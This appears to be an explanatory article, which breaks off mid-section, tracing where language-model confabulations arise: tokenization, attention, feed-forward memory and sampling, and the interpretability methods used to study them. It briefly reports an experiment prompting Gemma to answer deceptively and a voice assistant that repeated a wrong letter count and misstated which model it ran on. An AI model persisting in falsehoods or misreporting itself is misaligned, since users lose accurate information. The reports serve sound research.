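# Where confabulations originate inside a transformer: tokenization, attention, feed-forward memory and sampling

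## How a transformer produces a statement, and how an error is traced to one of its parts

A large language model is a program that continues text. It uses the passage so far to compute a probability for every possible next piece of text, picks one, adds it to the passage and repeats. Nearly all current chatbots use one design, the decoder-only transformer. Their output includes sentences that are false, or that nothing in the prompt or the training data supports, and these sentences read just like the correct ones. People usually call such a sentence a hallucination, though the medical term "confabulation" fits better. A transformer has a few kinds of parts that do different work, so it makes sense to ask which part a given false sentence came from. Researchers can now sometimes answer this by experiment.

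### Confabulation and hallucination

In medicine, confabulation is a memory disorder in which patients with certain kinds of brain damage describe events that never happened, usually with great confidence and no intention to deceive. In a 1987 study of Korsakoff and Alzheimer patients, Kopelman distinguished spontaneous confabulation, which is elaborate and confident, from provoked confabulation, a briefer wrong answer to a direct question. *The Character of Confabulation* applies this distinction to 200 answers to trivia questions from a small language model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. The analogy with patients covers only outward behaviour. When the model reasoned step by step before answering, it attempted every question and confabulated on 66% of them. Without this reasoning, it refused 69% of the time. Accuracy rose from 3% to 17% with reasoning, so a benchmark that counts only right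 answers would show an improvement but not the change from refusing to inventing answers.

*Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024) uses "confabulation" in a stricter sense, for claims that are both wrong and arbitrary. An answer is arbitrary if it changes with irrelevant details such as the random seed, the number that initializes the random choice of words. For example, when asked about the target of the drug sotorasib, a model sometimes gives the correct protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes the incorrect G12D, although the instructions are identical each time. Farquhar and colleagues exclude lies in pursuit of a reward, systematic failures of reasoning, and answers that are consistently wrong because the training data contained a misconception. They think a single label for all these errors is unhelpful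 because different mechanisms produce the similar symptoms.

The restriction suits their purpose of detecting confabulations. They sample several answers to one question, group the answers that share a meaning, and treat a wide spread of meanings as a warning. But the restriction excludes too much for tracing errors. An answer that is wrong in the same way every time also has an origin inside the model, and a stable error is often easier to study than an erratic one. In the broader sense, a confabulation is any false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact, with no sign that it is guessing.

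"Hallucination" is an even looser term. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) traces the word from machine translation, where it meant output unrelated to the source sentence, to summarisation, where it meant anything the document did not support, even if true. It is now applied to almost any factual error. The paper gives an example where the older and newer senses disagree. A prompt states that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street and then asks where he lives, and the model replies that Holmes is fictional and has no real address. A summarisation researcher would call this reply a hallucination, but a question-answering researcher would not. The paper proposes that anyone who uses the word should first name the reference world against which claims count as true, and the rule for settling conflicts between sources.

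The most important distinction in tracing an error is whether the output contradicts the context or the world. The context is all the text the model can read when it writes the next piece: the prompt, any documents, and its own output so far. In an example from *The Map of Misbelief* (2025), the context gives Google's founding year as 2001 and the model answers 1998, which is correct but contradicts the context. In *HalluLens*, Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) also compare answers with the training data. A model whose training ended in September 2023 may answer that the latest Summer Olympics took place in Tokyo. They do not count this as a hallucination because the answer, though out of date, agrees with the training data. They do count a fluent description of Storyhouse, a Hong Kong bookshop that does not exist.

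These standards offer a first clue to where an error began. An answer that contradicts the context suggests a fault on the route that carries information from the prompt to the output. A description of a nonexistent bookshop suggests a fault in what the model has stored, or in whatever should have made it decline to answer. Both explanations are tentative until an experiment confirms them.

### From a prompt to the next word

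Take the prompt "Fado is the national music of", which should continue with "Portugal".

A program called the tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, pieces that are often shorter than a word. One tokenizer might produce "F", "ado", " is", " the", " national", " music" and " of", while another keeps "Fado" whole. Each token has a number in a fixed vocabulary, and the transformer receives only these numbers, not the letters.

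The next step is a lookup. The embedding matrix $W_E$ holds one row for each vocabulary entry, a list of typically several thousand numbers, and the token's row becomes its starting vector. In the notation of Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, the vector for token $t_i$ at position $i$ is

$$x_i^0 = W_E[t_i] + p_i,$$

where $p_i$ encodes the position. Most recent models drop $p_i$ and build the position into the attention step instead.

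From here on the model keeps one running vector per token, the residual stream. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, each with an attention block and a feed-forward block, and each block adds its result to what is already there. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, write the vector after layer $\ell$ as

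$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell}\big(\mathrm{Attn}_k + \mathrm{FFN}_k\big).$$

Because the result is a sum, an experimenter can measure how much each block contributed to it, or remove one contribution. The formula omits the normalisation steps between blocks, which mostly rescale the terms for a fixed input.

Attention moves information between positions. It is the only part of the transformer that does so, and whatever the last position receives from earlier in the prompt must arrive this way. Each attention block contains several heads that work in parallel. With the vectors of all positions stacked as the rows of a matrix $X$, a head computes queries $Q = XW_Q$, keys $K = XW_K$ and values $V = XW_V$, and then

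$$\mathrm{head}(X) = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}} + M\right) V\,W_O .$$

The query at " of" encodes what kind of information is relevant there, and the key at each earlier position encodes what kind of information that position holds. Their product is a matching score. Dividing by $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the length of a query, keeps the scores in a workable range. The mask $M$ blocks every later position, so no token uses text that follows it. The softmax function (formula below) turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and the head copies a weighted mixture of the values into the residual stream through the output matrix $W_O$. In the fado example, some head at " of" may put most of its weight on "ado", where earlier layers have assembled information about the genre. Zhang and colleagues point out that queries and keys determine which positions a head attends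 to, while the value and output matrices determine what it copies. A head can therefore attend to the right position and still copy the wrong content.

The feed-forward block works on each position separately. For a single vector $x$ it computes

$$\mathrm{FFN}(x) = W_2\,\sigma(W_1 x + b_1) + b_2 = \sum_j \sigma(k_j\cdot x + b_{1,j})\,v_j + b_2 .$$

In the version on the right, each unit $j$, called a neuron, has a key $k_j$ (a row of $W_1$) and a value $v_j$ (a column of $W_2$). The product $k_j\cdot x$ measures how well the current vector matches the key. The nonlinear function $\sigma$ turns this product into a response strength, which sets how much of $v_j$ the neuron adds to the stream. A neuron whose key matches "fado, a genre, country wanted" could add a vector that favours "Portugal", which is why many researchers treat these blocks as the model's store of facts. Many current models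 add a gate to this formula, but researchers still commonly interpret it in terms of keys and values.

After the last layer the model multiplies the vector at " of" by an unembedding matrix $W_U$, which yields one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. Softmax converts the logits $z_i$ into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}} .$$

Exponentiation makes every score positive and stretches the gaps between them, and division by the total makes the results add up to one. The temperature $T$ is a setting the operator chooses. Low values sharpen the distribution and high values flatten it. Suppose only three tokens were in play, with logits of 5, 3 and 2:

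| Token | Logit | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portugal | 5 | 98.0% | 84.4% | 62.9% |
| Spain | 3 | 1.8% | 11.4% | 23.1% |
| Brazil | 2 | 0.2% | 4.2% | 14.0% |

Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, so it would give "Portugal" at any temperature. Sampling picks a token at random according to the probabilities, and at a temperature of 1 it would give a wrong country about one time in six. The model then adds the chosen token to the context for the next step. If it draws "Spain", it continues from "Fado is the national music of Spain", and nothing in the text shows that "Spain" had only a one-in-nine chance of being chosen.

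The softmax probabilities also add up to one however little the model has stored about fado, so the model always produces some token. It can abstain (decline to answer or write that it does not know) only if the tokens of that reply are chosen over those of an answer.

### Where a false statement could begin

The sequence suggests five possible origins, and each predicts a different experimental result.

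- The tokenizer may cut the text so that the model lacks information a human reader would take for granted. In that case the error should go away when the same characters reach the model in different pieces.
- Attention may fetch the wrong item from the context or garble the right one. Replacing a head's output with its output from a correct run should then repair the answer.
- The feed-forward layers may hold a weak or false association, or none. A wrong answer then leads even under greedy decoding, and supplying the fact in the prompt should help.
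- An internal check on whether to answer may fail. Strengthening the signal for abstention should turn the invention into "I don't know", without supplying the missing fact.
- Sampling may pick a poor token although a better one had the highest probability. Greedy decoding should remove the error.

Bang and colleagues sort the sources of hallucination by how the model became faulty. Their categories are gaps in the training data, contradictory or noisy data, and modelling errors, which include problems with the training procedure and the decoding algorithm. The five origins above are instead sorted by where the fault appears during a single run, and one error can appear on both lists. Several origins can also combine. For example, a weak memory produces a flat distribution, and sampling from it produces a different false answer each time.

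### Reading the model's internal vectors

The simplest way to look inside a transformer is to read its prediction at an intermediate layer. The logit lens, which the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, does this by multiplying the residual stream at that layer by the unembedding matrix, $W_U h_\ell$, as if the layer were the last. This produces a ranked list of tokens for each layer, which can show where in the network a confabulated answer starts to rank above the true one.

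The list needs care. According to *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025), early layers mostly rank very frequent tokens first, as a statistical guess from little information, and deeper layers replace them with rarer tokens that fit the context. A wrong word at the top in layer 3 is therefore weak evidence that the error began there. Intermediate vectors may also use a different internal format from the one $W_U$ expects. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that the plain method failed to give plausible predictions for the models BLOOM and GPT-Neo. The repair, the tuned lens, trains a small translation for each layer:

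$$\mathrm{logits}_\ell = W_U(W_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell).$$

The translation is trained to match the model's final output, so it can skip intermediate steps of the computation and show the final answer too early. Both lenses reveal what information a vector contains, as *PatchLens* (2026) stresses for the plain one. A token that ranks first at layer 10 may be gone by the end, and later layers may depend on information that never ranks first.

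To find out whether a vector $h_\ell$ encodes a property, such as whether a statement is true, researchers train a probe, a simple classifier that takes the vector as input: $\hat y = g(W_{\text{probe}}h_\ell + b)$, where $g$ turns the score into a prediction. High accuracy on new examples indicates that the property is present in the vector. However, a flexible enough classifier can also memorise noise, so careful researchers train a second probe on randomly assigned labels and report the difference between the two accuracies. Low accuracy is hard to interpret because the property may be present in a form the probe is too simple to detect.

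A sparse autoencoder needs no labels. It is a separate small network that learns to rebuild a model's internal vector $h$ from a few entries of a large dictionary. In $h \approx Dz$, the columns of $D$ are directions and $z$ is a long list of strengths, nearly all zero. Training minimises

$$\|h - Dz\|_2^2 + \lambda\|z\|_1,$$

in which the first term penalises poor reconstruction and the second penalises using many entries at once. The directions, called features, often respond to something a person can name, such as a city or a programming error, and researchers label them by collecting the texts that activate them most strongly. Barez and colleagues list the weaknesses. In a poorly tuned autoencoder 10 to 50% of the dictionary may never activate, several features may encode the same concept, and a second training run from a different random start can give a different set. A newer method,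 Circuit Tracer, replaces the feed-forward layers with a sparse approximation of this kind and draws a graph of how features influence one another on one prompt. Its graphs are only as accurate as the approximation.

All of these methods, like the older practice of plotting attention weights, observe the model without interfering with it. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) reviews experiments in which researchers substituted very different attention patterns and obtained identical predictions. A large weight on a word is therefore poor evidence that the word affected the prediction.

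### From information that is present to information the model uses

A probe can succeed on information that no later layer uses. Elazar and colleagues made this point in 2021 with amnesic probing, which removes from the vectors the directions that a probe relies on and measures whether the model's behaviour changes. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) summarises their result as showing that a probe's accuracy did not correlate with the property's importance for the task.

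Being able to read information from a layer with a probe does not reliably show that the layer's vectors affect the answer. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) tested this in transformers that count objects in images. In the middle layers, swapping the vectors at the objects' positions changed the answer, although probes could recover little about the count from them. In the final layer, a probe could read the count from the vectors at those positions, but swapping them no longer affected the answer, so an investigator using only a probe would have picked the wrong layer.

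Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, ran a closer test on the language model Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. They gave it factual statements and instructed it to answer "True" or "False" deceptively. Using a sparse autoencoder with 16,384 features, they ranked the features by how closely each aligned with a probe that reads truth from the model's vectors, and again by how sensitive the model's answer was to each. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings. Removing 16 features from both rankings flipped 13% of answers, and removing 54 flipped 27%. Removing features that ranked high only for alignment with the probe flipped 6%, although these features had a large effect on the probe's own reading. Removing random features flipped 1%.

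The gap narrowed to 12.2% against 8.5%, with random features still at 1%, when the team chose the features on one half of the data and tested them on the other. The experiment also covered only one model on a two-word task. The flips did not make the model more truthful. Among 800 statements, 86 answers changed from "True" to "False" and four changed the other way, so the features push towards one answer whether or not it is correct. In work on confabulation, a probe that distinguishes true from false answers with high accuracy may be detecting features that contributed little to producing those answers.

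### Changing the model's internal vectors

Ablation means removing a part of the model and observing what changes. The experimenter sets an attention head's output to zero or to its average over many texts. Using the average disturbs later layers less because they more often receive values near it. If the behaviour disappears, it depended on that part. Dependence alone does not show that an error originates there, since deleting the embedding matrix would also stop a model from giving the wrong date for a battle. To be convincing, an ablation must change the false answer and leave unrelated answers as they were.

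A part can matter even if removing it changes little. Kadem and Zheng describe an experiment on BERT, an earlier language model, in which researchers removed the 144 heads one at a time and found that most removals made little difference. If two heads do the same work, researchers will see no effect until they remove both, and then the effect will be large. Later layers can also compensate for a missing part.

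Activation patching replaces a vector with one from another run of the same model, so the substitute is at least a vector the model really produces. Suppose the second prompt is "Flamenco is the national music of". In the fado run the logit of "Portugal" exceeds that of "Spain" by 2, as in the table above. The experimenter repeats the fado run, but at one component $S$ inserts the vector $\tilde h_S$ that the same component produced for flamenco, and lets the remaining layers compute as usual. With $M$ now standing for the margin between the two logits, and a fall in that margin to −1, the effect of the component is

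$$s_S(x) = M\big(f(x)\big) - M\big(f(x_{[S\leftarrow \tilde h_S]})\big) = 2 - (-1) = 3 .$$

To trace a confabulation, a researcher pairs a prompt that produces the error with a close variant that does not, then copies, or "patches", vectors from the correct run into the faulty one until the answer is correct. The choice of variant matters because patching can locate only what differs between the two runs. The informative patches are small and made in early layers. Copying the whole residual stream at the last layer repairs any answer, because that vector already carries the result of everything before it.

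Patching can also test whether a set of components is necessary or sufficient for a behaviour. The set is necessary if the behaviour degrades without it, and sufficient if the behaviour survives when everything outside the set carries vectors from a corrupted run. Barez and colleagues report that researchers rarely find a small set that is both, and that the sets they do find typically explain 60 to 80% of the variation in the behaviour. A claim that one head "causes" an error usually means that the head accounts for a large share of it.

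Steering adds a vector instead of swapping one. A common recipe takes the average internal vector over prompts that a model refuses, subtracts the average over prompts that it answers, and adds a multiple of the difference to the residual stream during a new run:

$$\tilde h_\ell = h_\ell + \alpha v .$$

Steering with a suitable strength $\alpha$ reliably makes models refuse more or less often, which makes it the natural tool for studying abstention. Barez and colleagues warn that the added vector may affect several features at once or work through a pathway the model does not normally use, and that a direction found on one set of prompts may fail on another. If strong steering makes a model write "I don't know" about a nonexistent bookshop, the direction can produce abstention. Determining whether the model originally invented an answer because the signal along that direction was too weak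 requires measurements from the unsteered run.

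## A separator and a seahorse: errors that begin with how text is cut into tokens

A transformer receives token numbers instead of letters, so people blame the tokenizer for many odd mistakes, such as miscounting the r's in "strawberry". In published tests that gave models the same characters split into different tokens, the change fixed some errors almost entirely and others only slightly.

### Byte-pair encoding

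Most current models cut text with byte-pair encoding (BPE), which *Broken Tokens?* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes as follows. A program builds the vocabulary from a large body of text, starting with single bytes, the units in which computers store text. An English letter takes one byte, a Chinese character usually three and most emoji at least four. The program then counts all pairs of neighbouring tokens, makes the most frequent pair into a new token, and repeats this until the vocabulary is large enough.

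Suppose the text contains "sea" six times, "heal" four times, "seal" three times and "heat" twice. The first three merges are:

| Merge | Most frequent pair | Count | New token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | e + a | 15 | ea |
| 2 | s + ea | 9 | sea |
| 3 | h + ea | 6 | hea |

To cut new text, the tokenizer splits it into bytes and applies the merges in the order it learned them. "Seal" goes from s·e·a·l to s·ea·l and then to sea·l, while "ideal" ends up as i·d·ea·l. Both words contain "ea", which has its own token, but that token remains only in "ideal" because a later merge combined it with the "s" in "seal".

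Most tokenizers also split text at spaces before merging, so no token can span two words. The space usually stays attached to the word after it. A common word such as "February" therefore has one token with the space and another without it, which is used at the start of a line or after a bracket.

Some writers call this procedure lossy. Ayoobi, Armstrong and Mukherjee (2026), in *Say Anything but This*, do so, although the same paper describes byte-level BPE as a lossless encoding. The second description is correct. Joining the bytes of the tokens restores any text $x$ exactly:

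$$\mathrm{decode}(\mathrm{encode}(x)) = x .$$

Decoding a token sequence into text and encoding that text again does not always return the original tokens. For example, the sequence s·ea·l decodes to "seal", but the tokenizer would never produce that sequence. The number of such alternative sequences grows exponentially with the length of the text.

A few tokenizers lose text. *TokSuite* (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, 2026) mentions that the tokenizer of Google's T5 model cannot represent curly braces and so handles many programming languages badly. The tokenizer of the multilingual model XGLM converts decorative Unicode letters into plain ones before splitting the text into tokens, so the model receives the same input whichever kind the user typed.

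Even with a lossless tokenizer, the model has no direct access to the letters inside a token. The number for "sea" contains no trace of s, e or a, so the model has to learn how its tokens are spelled from training text, for example from passages that spell words out. It also has no stable form for a string, because the same letters can be split into different tokens depending on the text next to them.

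Random identifiers show the instability well. A UUID (universally unique identifier) is a label of 32 hexadecimal digits in five groups, which software uses to name files, users and database records. The tokenizer of Llama 3.1 groups decimal digits in threes from the left, so that "1000000" becomes 100·000·0, and it lets a hyphen join the letters after it. Under these rules the UUID 7c1e0b52-9f40-4ad7-b3c8-2d6100fade95 falls into pieces like these:

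`7 c 1 e 0 b 52 - 9 f 40 - 4 ad 7 -b 3 c 8 - 2 d 610 0 fade 95`

The identifier's 36 characters are split into 26 tokens of one to four characters each, and the cuts don't follow its five groups. One token is an English word with its own learned associations. Changing the first "c" to a "3" would replace the three tokens 7·c·1 with the single token 731. This irregularity complicates the task for any model that must copy an identifier exactly.

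### A separator that disappears inside a string

*Debugging Code World Models* (Rahmani, 2026) gives an example in which a shifted token boundary coincides with a wrong answer from CWM, a language model trained to simulate Python programs by writing out the value of every variable after each line. One test program splits the string "a-.-.b" at each "-." separator. The two separators are adjacent, so the correct result is "a", an empty string and "b", but CWM answered "a", "-" and "b".

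On its own, "-." is a single token with the number 14863. Inside the longer string the tokenizer produces five other tokens:

| Token number | 64 | 12 | 12898 | 13 | 65 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | a | - | .- | . | b |

The middle token joins the end of one separator to the start of the next. Token 14863 does not occur, so CWM cannot find the separator by matching tokens. It would have to rely on what it has learned about how the pieces are spelled.

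Rahmani's other example fits this account less well. The program searches for " B " (with a space on each side) in " BaB ", where it does not occur. The first token of the search pattern is again missing from the tokens of the longer string. A model that only matched tokens would correctly find no match, but CWM gave one at position 1. So a missing token coincides with an overlooked separator in one case and an invented match in the other. Unstable tokens may make both tasks harder, but we cannot predict from them which wrong answer the model will give.

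More broadly, CWM was more likely to be wrong when the output was a text string. On CruxEval-O, a set of 800 short Python programs, it predicted 85% of outputs correctly. Strings made up 46% of the outputs but 73% of the wrong answers. On HumanEval, another set of programs, strings made up 17% of the outputs and 44% of the wrong answers.

Rahmani then had CWM simulate programs that apply several simple functions in a row. With numbers, lists, single characters and four other non-string types, it was right every time, even with five functions, though he tested only ten programs of each type. For strings he kept the 15 functions that CWM handled well on their own, with an average accuracy of 95.3%. If each step failed independently at that rate, accuracy after $d$ steps would be about $0.953^d$. The observed figures are far lower:

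| Functions in a row | Expected if steps fail independently | Observed | After rewriting the failed programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 91% | 75% | 78% |
| 3 | 87% | 58% | 63% |
| 4 | 82% | 39% | 43% |
| 5 | 79% | 25% | 28% |

Rahmani argues that each function changes the string and therefore the whole token sequence, so small errors compound. But nested functions also produce longer strings that look less like ordinary text, which could be hard for a model with any tokenizer.

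The last column comes from a partial test. Rahmani rewrote the failed programs to store every intermediate value in its own variable and carry out some searches one character at a time. If hidden characters were the main problem, this should have helped a good deal, but it recovered only three to five percentage points. However, the character-by-character version covers only searches for a single character, not the splitting function, so it did not test the "-." case. Rahmani did not run the direct experiment, which would be to feed CWM "a-.-.b" with both separators kept as whole tokens. The separator remains a plausible but unproven example of a tokenization error.

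### Edits that change the tokens and leave the text alone

The same word can often be split into tokens in more than one way, and this can also matter when a model writes. Ayoobi and colleagues took news articles, put 5% of the content words in square brackets, and asked open models from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families to replace only those words. Across more than 11,000 trials, the models sometimes returned the original word made up of different tokens, which the team calls a phantom edit.

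Ayoobi and colleagues sort these cases into eight types. Some swap "February" with a leading space for "February" without one. Others break up a word. For example, "unbelievable", a single token with the number 66917, comes back as un·bel·ievable. "HIV" may return as H·IV, and a name such as "Dormer" as D·orm·er. Larger models in the same family did not reliably do better at the task. The researchers conclude that the models operate under an illusion in which the new token numbers count internally as a successful replacement.

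The brackets may be a simpler explanation for some of these cases. The tokenizer uses the version of a word without a leading space directly after a bracket, and the version with one in a running sentence. If a model ignores the instruction and copies the word but changes what comes directly before it, the token can change even though the model has made no mistake about tokens. In Gemma3-4B, the only model for which the team counted tokens, about 72% of phantom edits replaced one token with another, mostly these space variants. Words split into several tokens are better evidence for the team's interpretation, because neither the brackets nor the sentence requires the split. About 20% of Gemma3-4B's phantom edits used more tokens than the input, though some only added a separate token for a space.

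Ayoobi and colleagues also barred the models from writing the particular tokens that had produced phantom edits. The rate of such edits fell to between 0 and 5%, and most models also left fewer words unchanged. The team sees this as proof that the models could do the task all along. But banning the tokens that spell a word also stops the model from copying that word, so it has to write something else, whatever caused the original failure.

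Whatever the explanation for phantom edits, a model that writes un·bel·ievable must then read back a token sequence that its tokenizer would not have produced. *Weird Re-Tokenization, Symmetries and Compression*, a 2026 research agenda, warns that safety training on normally tokenized text may not carry over to such sequences.

### Models reading text in unfamiliar pieces

Zheng and colleagues ran the recutting test on a large scale. They took 20 standard benchmarks and kept every character of the questions, but cut the text in ways the models had never met in training. One version split tokens at random into smaller valid ones, and another used single characters throughout. The models kept most of their accuracy:

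| Model | Accuracy retained with random cuts | Accuracy retained with single characters |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 87.7% | 79.4% |
| OLMo-2-7B-Instruct | 73.1% | 62.0% |

These results count against the general claim that models cannot recognise a word in an unusual spelling. A model that answers science questions split into single letters must be putting the words back together somewhere in its layers. Some losses were much larger than the average. With single characters, OLMo-2's score on an easy science test fell from 85.4% to 36.4%. Models that scored higher on normal text generally lost less.

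The tolerance comes mostly from instruction tuning, the stage of training in which a model learns to answer requests. Before that stage, models given text split into single characters produced garbled words such as "Yoou" and "haviin". Zheng and colleagues found that models treat the unusual cuts as misspellings both before and after tuning. A model that only continues text imitates them, while a tuned model answers in its normal style.

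Cutting the text differently improved answers on some tasks, which gives a rough measure of how many errors the usual tokenization had caused. Splitting text into single characters raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy at counting letters from 66.5% to 73.5%, removing about a fifth of its errors. On multiple-choice questions about what a piece of code does, accuracy rose from 68.6% to 82.9%, removing nearly half. The biggest gain was in arithmetic with ten-digit numbers, where grouping the digits in threes from the right, as people do with commas, raised accuracy from 36.5% to 70.2%.

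The usual digit grouping caused more than half of the arithmetic errors, but giving the model each letter separately removed only a fifth of the letter-counting errors. That fifth may understate the effect of tokenization, because unfamiliar input causes some errors of its own. Even so, the model's inability to see individual letters explains at most part of its "strawberry" mistake.

### Fourteen models that differ only in their tokenizer

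Recutting shows how a trained model handles unfamiliar pieces, but not how it would have turned out with another tokenizer. To study this, Altıntaş and colleagues trained 14 models of about one billion parameters, each with a different existing tokenizer, from GPT-2's to one that treats every byte as a token. All had the same architecture, training data and starting values, including identical starting vectors for any token that two vocabularies shared.

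The team tested them on about 5,000 questions in English, Chinese, Farsi, Italian and Turkish, such as the capital of France, with realistic disturbances like typing errors, missing accents and lost spaces. In Turkish, losing the space in "gün sayısı" (number of days) makes the Llama 3.2 tokenizer produce gü·ns·ay·ısı, which breaks up the first word. The measure is the relative drop in accuracy,

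$$\frac{\mathrm{Acc}_{\mathrm{clean}} - \mathrm{Acc}_{\mathrm{disturbed}}}{\mathrm{Acc}_{\mathrm{clean}}},$$

so a model that falls from 80% to 60% scores 0.25. The average drop was 0.24. The best tokenizer, TokenMonster, had a drop of 0.17 and the worst, Mistral's Tekken, one of 0.27. TokenMonster has only 32,000 tokens, all learned from English, but it limits the number of ways in which it can spell a word. It does not, for instance, keep separate tokens for "hello" with and without a space. This supports the view that unstable spelling does harm, although TokenMonster's model was also less accurate on clean text.

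Model size made little difference. With the Llama 3.2 tokenizer, models of 300 million, one billion and seven billion parameters had drops of 0.26, 0.26 and 0.22. Altıntaş and colleagues conclude that the tokenizer matters more for robustness than scale does.

In the same comparison, most of the average drop seems to come from the changed characters themselves rather than from disrupted token merges. The model that reads single bytes has no merges for a typing error to disrupt, yet it still had a drop of 0.22, close to the average. It lost less than average on English spelling errors (0.04 against 0.11) but the same as average on decorative Unicode letters (0.53). XGLM lost only 0.11 on the decorative letters because its tokenizer had already turned them into plain ones. The comparison is imperfect because every model trained on 100 billion tokens, which is far less text when each token is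 a single byte.

### Glitch tokens and broken characters

Some tokenization errors come from tokens that rarely appeared in the model's training data. A developer may build the vocabulary from one collection of text and train the model on another. A username that was frequent in the first collection can get its own token but almost never occur in the second, so the token's vector stays close to its random starting value. When asked to repeat "SolidGoldMagikarp", OpenAI's text-davinci-003 replied "Distribute". When asked what it knew about "TheNitrome", it wrote about curry, but when the prompt had a space, as in "The Nitrome", it gave a sensible answer about a game studio of that name.

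These glitch tokens still turn up in newer models. *26th January 2025* (2025), an entry on Simon Willison's blog, describes a search for them in the 128,000-token vocabulary of DeepSeek-V3 and R1. Each prompt asked the model to repeat a string and nothing else. Given the token " Nameeee", the model sometimes returned an emoji and sometimes part of a mathematical expression. Researchers have since learned to find such tokens by examining a model's weights without running it, and have used this method to recover a known Chinese glitch token in OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B.

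A related weakness arises because tokenizers merge bytes by frequency, so a token can end in the middle of a character and hold, say, two of a Chinese character's three bytes. In *Improbable Bigrams* (2024), Jang and colleagues joined such fragments from different scripts into phrases that would almost never occur in training, and found that models often failed to handle them correctly. When they cut the same phrases into different tokens, the rate of hallucination in Llama 3.1 fell by 90%. This is the clearest case of an error that begins in the tokenizer, because only the cut changed, though it requires deliberately unlikely text. Together with the benchmark results of Zheng and colleagues, it suggests that fragments that rarely appeared together in training can do much more harm than unusual combinations of well-trained tokens, which have a limited effect.

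### An emoji that no token can spell

Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character, has no seahorse emoji. Its administrators rejected a proposal for one in 2018. In September 2025 users noticed that ChatGPT wrote insistently that the emoji existed, and that several models wrote a string of other animals in its place. SeahorseBench's *Seahorse Benchmark* (2025), which users set up in response, gives models a "delusion score" based on their answers.

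Theia Vogel used the logit lens to investigate the error in a 2025 blog post. In the middle layers of a Llama model, she found "sea" and "horse" near the top of the ranked tokens. Later layers added the bytes that many emoji begin with. The model had apparently combined "seahorse" with "emoji", as it would combine "fish" with "emoji" to produce a fish emoji.

The trouble comes at the output. *Is there a seahorse emoji?*, a blog post, quotes an explanation of this step that it credits to Brian Huang. To write "hello", a model must build a final vector close to the one that the output matrix holds for "hello". If $u_i$ is the output vector of token $i$, and the final vector is roughly a sum of a seahorse part and an emoji part, then the token's logit is

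$$z_i = u_i\cdot h \approx u_i\cdot v_{\text{seahorse}} + u_i\cdot v_{\text{emoji}} .$$

A fish emoji has a token that scores highly on both terms and completes it correctly, but a seahorse emoji has no such token, so the highest score goes to a neighbour such as a horse, a fish or a shell. That output then becomes part of the model's context. The model may detect the mismatch and generate an apology, but its next attempt uses the same output matrix, which still has no token to complete a seahorse.

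This accounts for the wrong animal but not for the "yes" that comes before it. The false claim that the emoji exists consists of ordinary words, all of which have tokens. *LLMs and the seahorse emoji* quotes two explanations from Vogel. The models may have learned the mistake from the many people who wrongly remember such an emoji, or they may have generalised, as a person might, from the many sea animals that Unicode does include. Either way, the false claim comes from training, and the missing token only prevents the model from producing the emoji.

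The code numbers that models invent support this reading. The software company Opper asked groups of models about the seahorse emoji in several polls, including *Is there a seahorse emoji?* In another of these polls, Mistral Large said that Unicode had added the emoji in 2019 as U+1F998, which is the kangaroo. Elsewhere, Grok 4.20 gave Opper U+1F9AC, which is the bison. A model can write any such number with ordinary letters and digits, so the vocabulary did not prevent a correct answer.

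### What newer models still get wrong

The seahorse error has become less common but still occurs. Several of the replies that Artificial Analysis' *Seahorse* collected in late 2025 correctly state that no such emoji exists. All five models in the Opper poll named above, including GPT-5.4, gave the same answer. In another Opper poll, six of eight models answered that the emoji does exist, and GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 supplied code numbers for it. Claude Opus 4.5 voted yes in an Opper poll, displayed a squid, and then withdrew the claim in the same reply. Grok 4.20 answered no in one poll and yes in another, so a single answer is weak evidence about a model. All of these models are at least a generation behind the current best.

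The evidence on the separator error and phantom edits is more limited. Rahmani studied one specialised model, and the largest model Ayoobi and colleagues studied had 30 billion parameters. TokSuite's extra tests on larger commercial-scale models showed only modest gains in robustness.

Letter counting still goes wrong in at least one current product. Landymore (2026), in *ChatGPT Straight Up Tries to Gaslight User After Being Confronted*, reports a viral video from September 2026 in which ChatGPT's voice mode counted three e's in "seventeen". It spelled the word aloud, with all four e's, and repeated that there were three. By then its context contained each letter separately, so tokenization hiding the letters cannot be the whole explanation. The voice mode also said it ran on GPT-6. An OpenAI employee replied that it runs on an older model, GPT-Live-1, which can pass questions to stronger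 models but had not done so here.

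## Miscopied strings: why a model can alter an identifier that is in front of it

To copy an identifier from its prompt, a model has to fetch each token from an earlier position, which only attention can do. Errors could come from the tokenizer, which cuts strings such as UUIDs into uneven pieces, or from the attention heads that look up the next piece. Two copying studies from 2026 suggest that the lookup is the more likely source. Frontier models copy long random strings almost without error, but often fail on strings that repeat the same pattern.

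### Induction heads

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes a circuit of two attention heads that copies text from the context. Suppose the prompt contains the order number K·7·Q and the model has just written "K" in its answer. In an early layer, a previous-token head has added the identity of the preceding token to the vector at each position, so the vector at "7" includes the information that it comes after "K". In a later layer, the induction head's query at the new "K" matches this information, so the head attends to "7" and raises that token's logit. Once the model has written "7", the same lookup leads to "Q".

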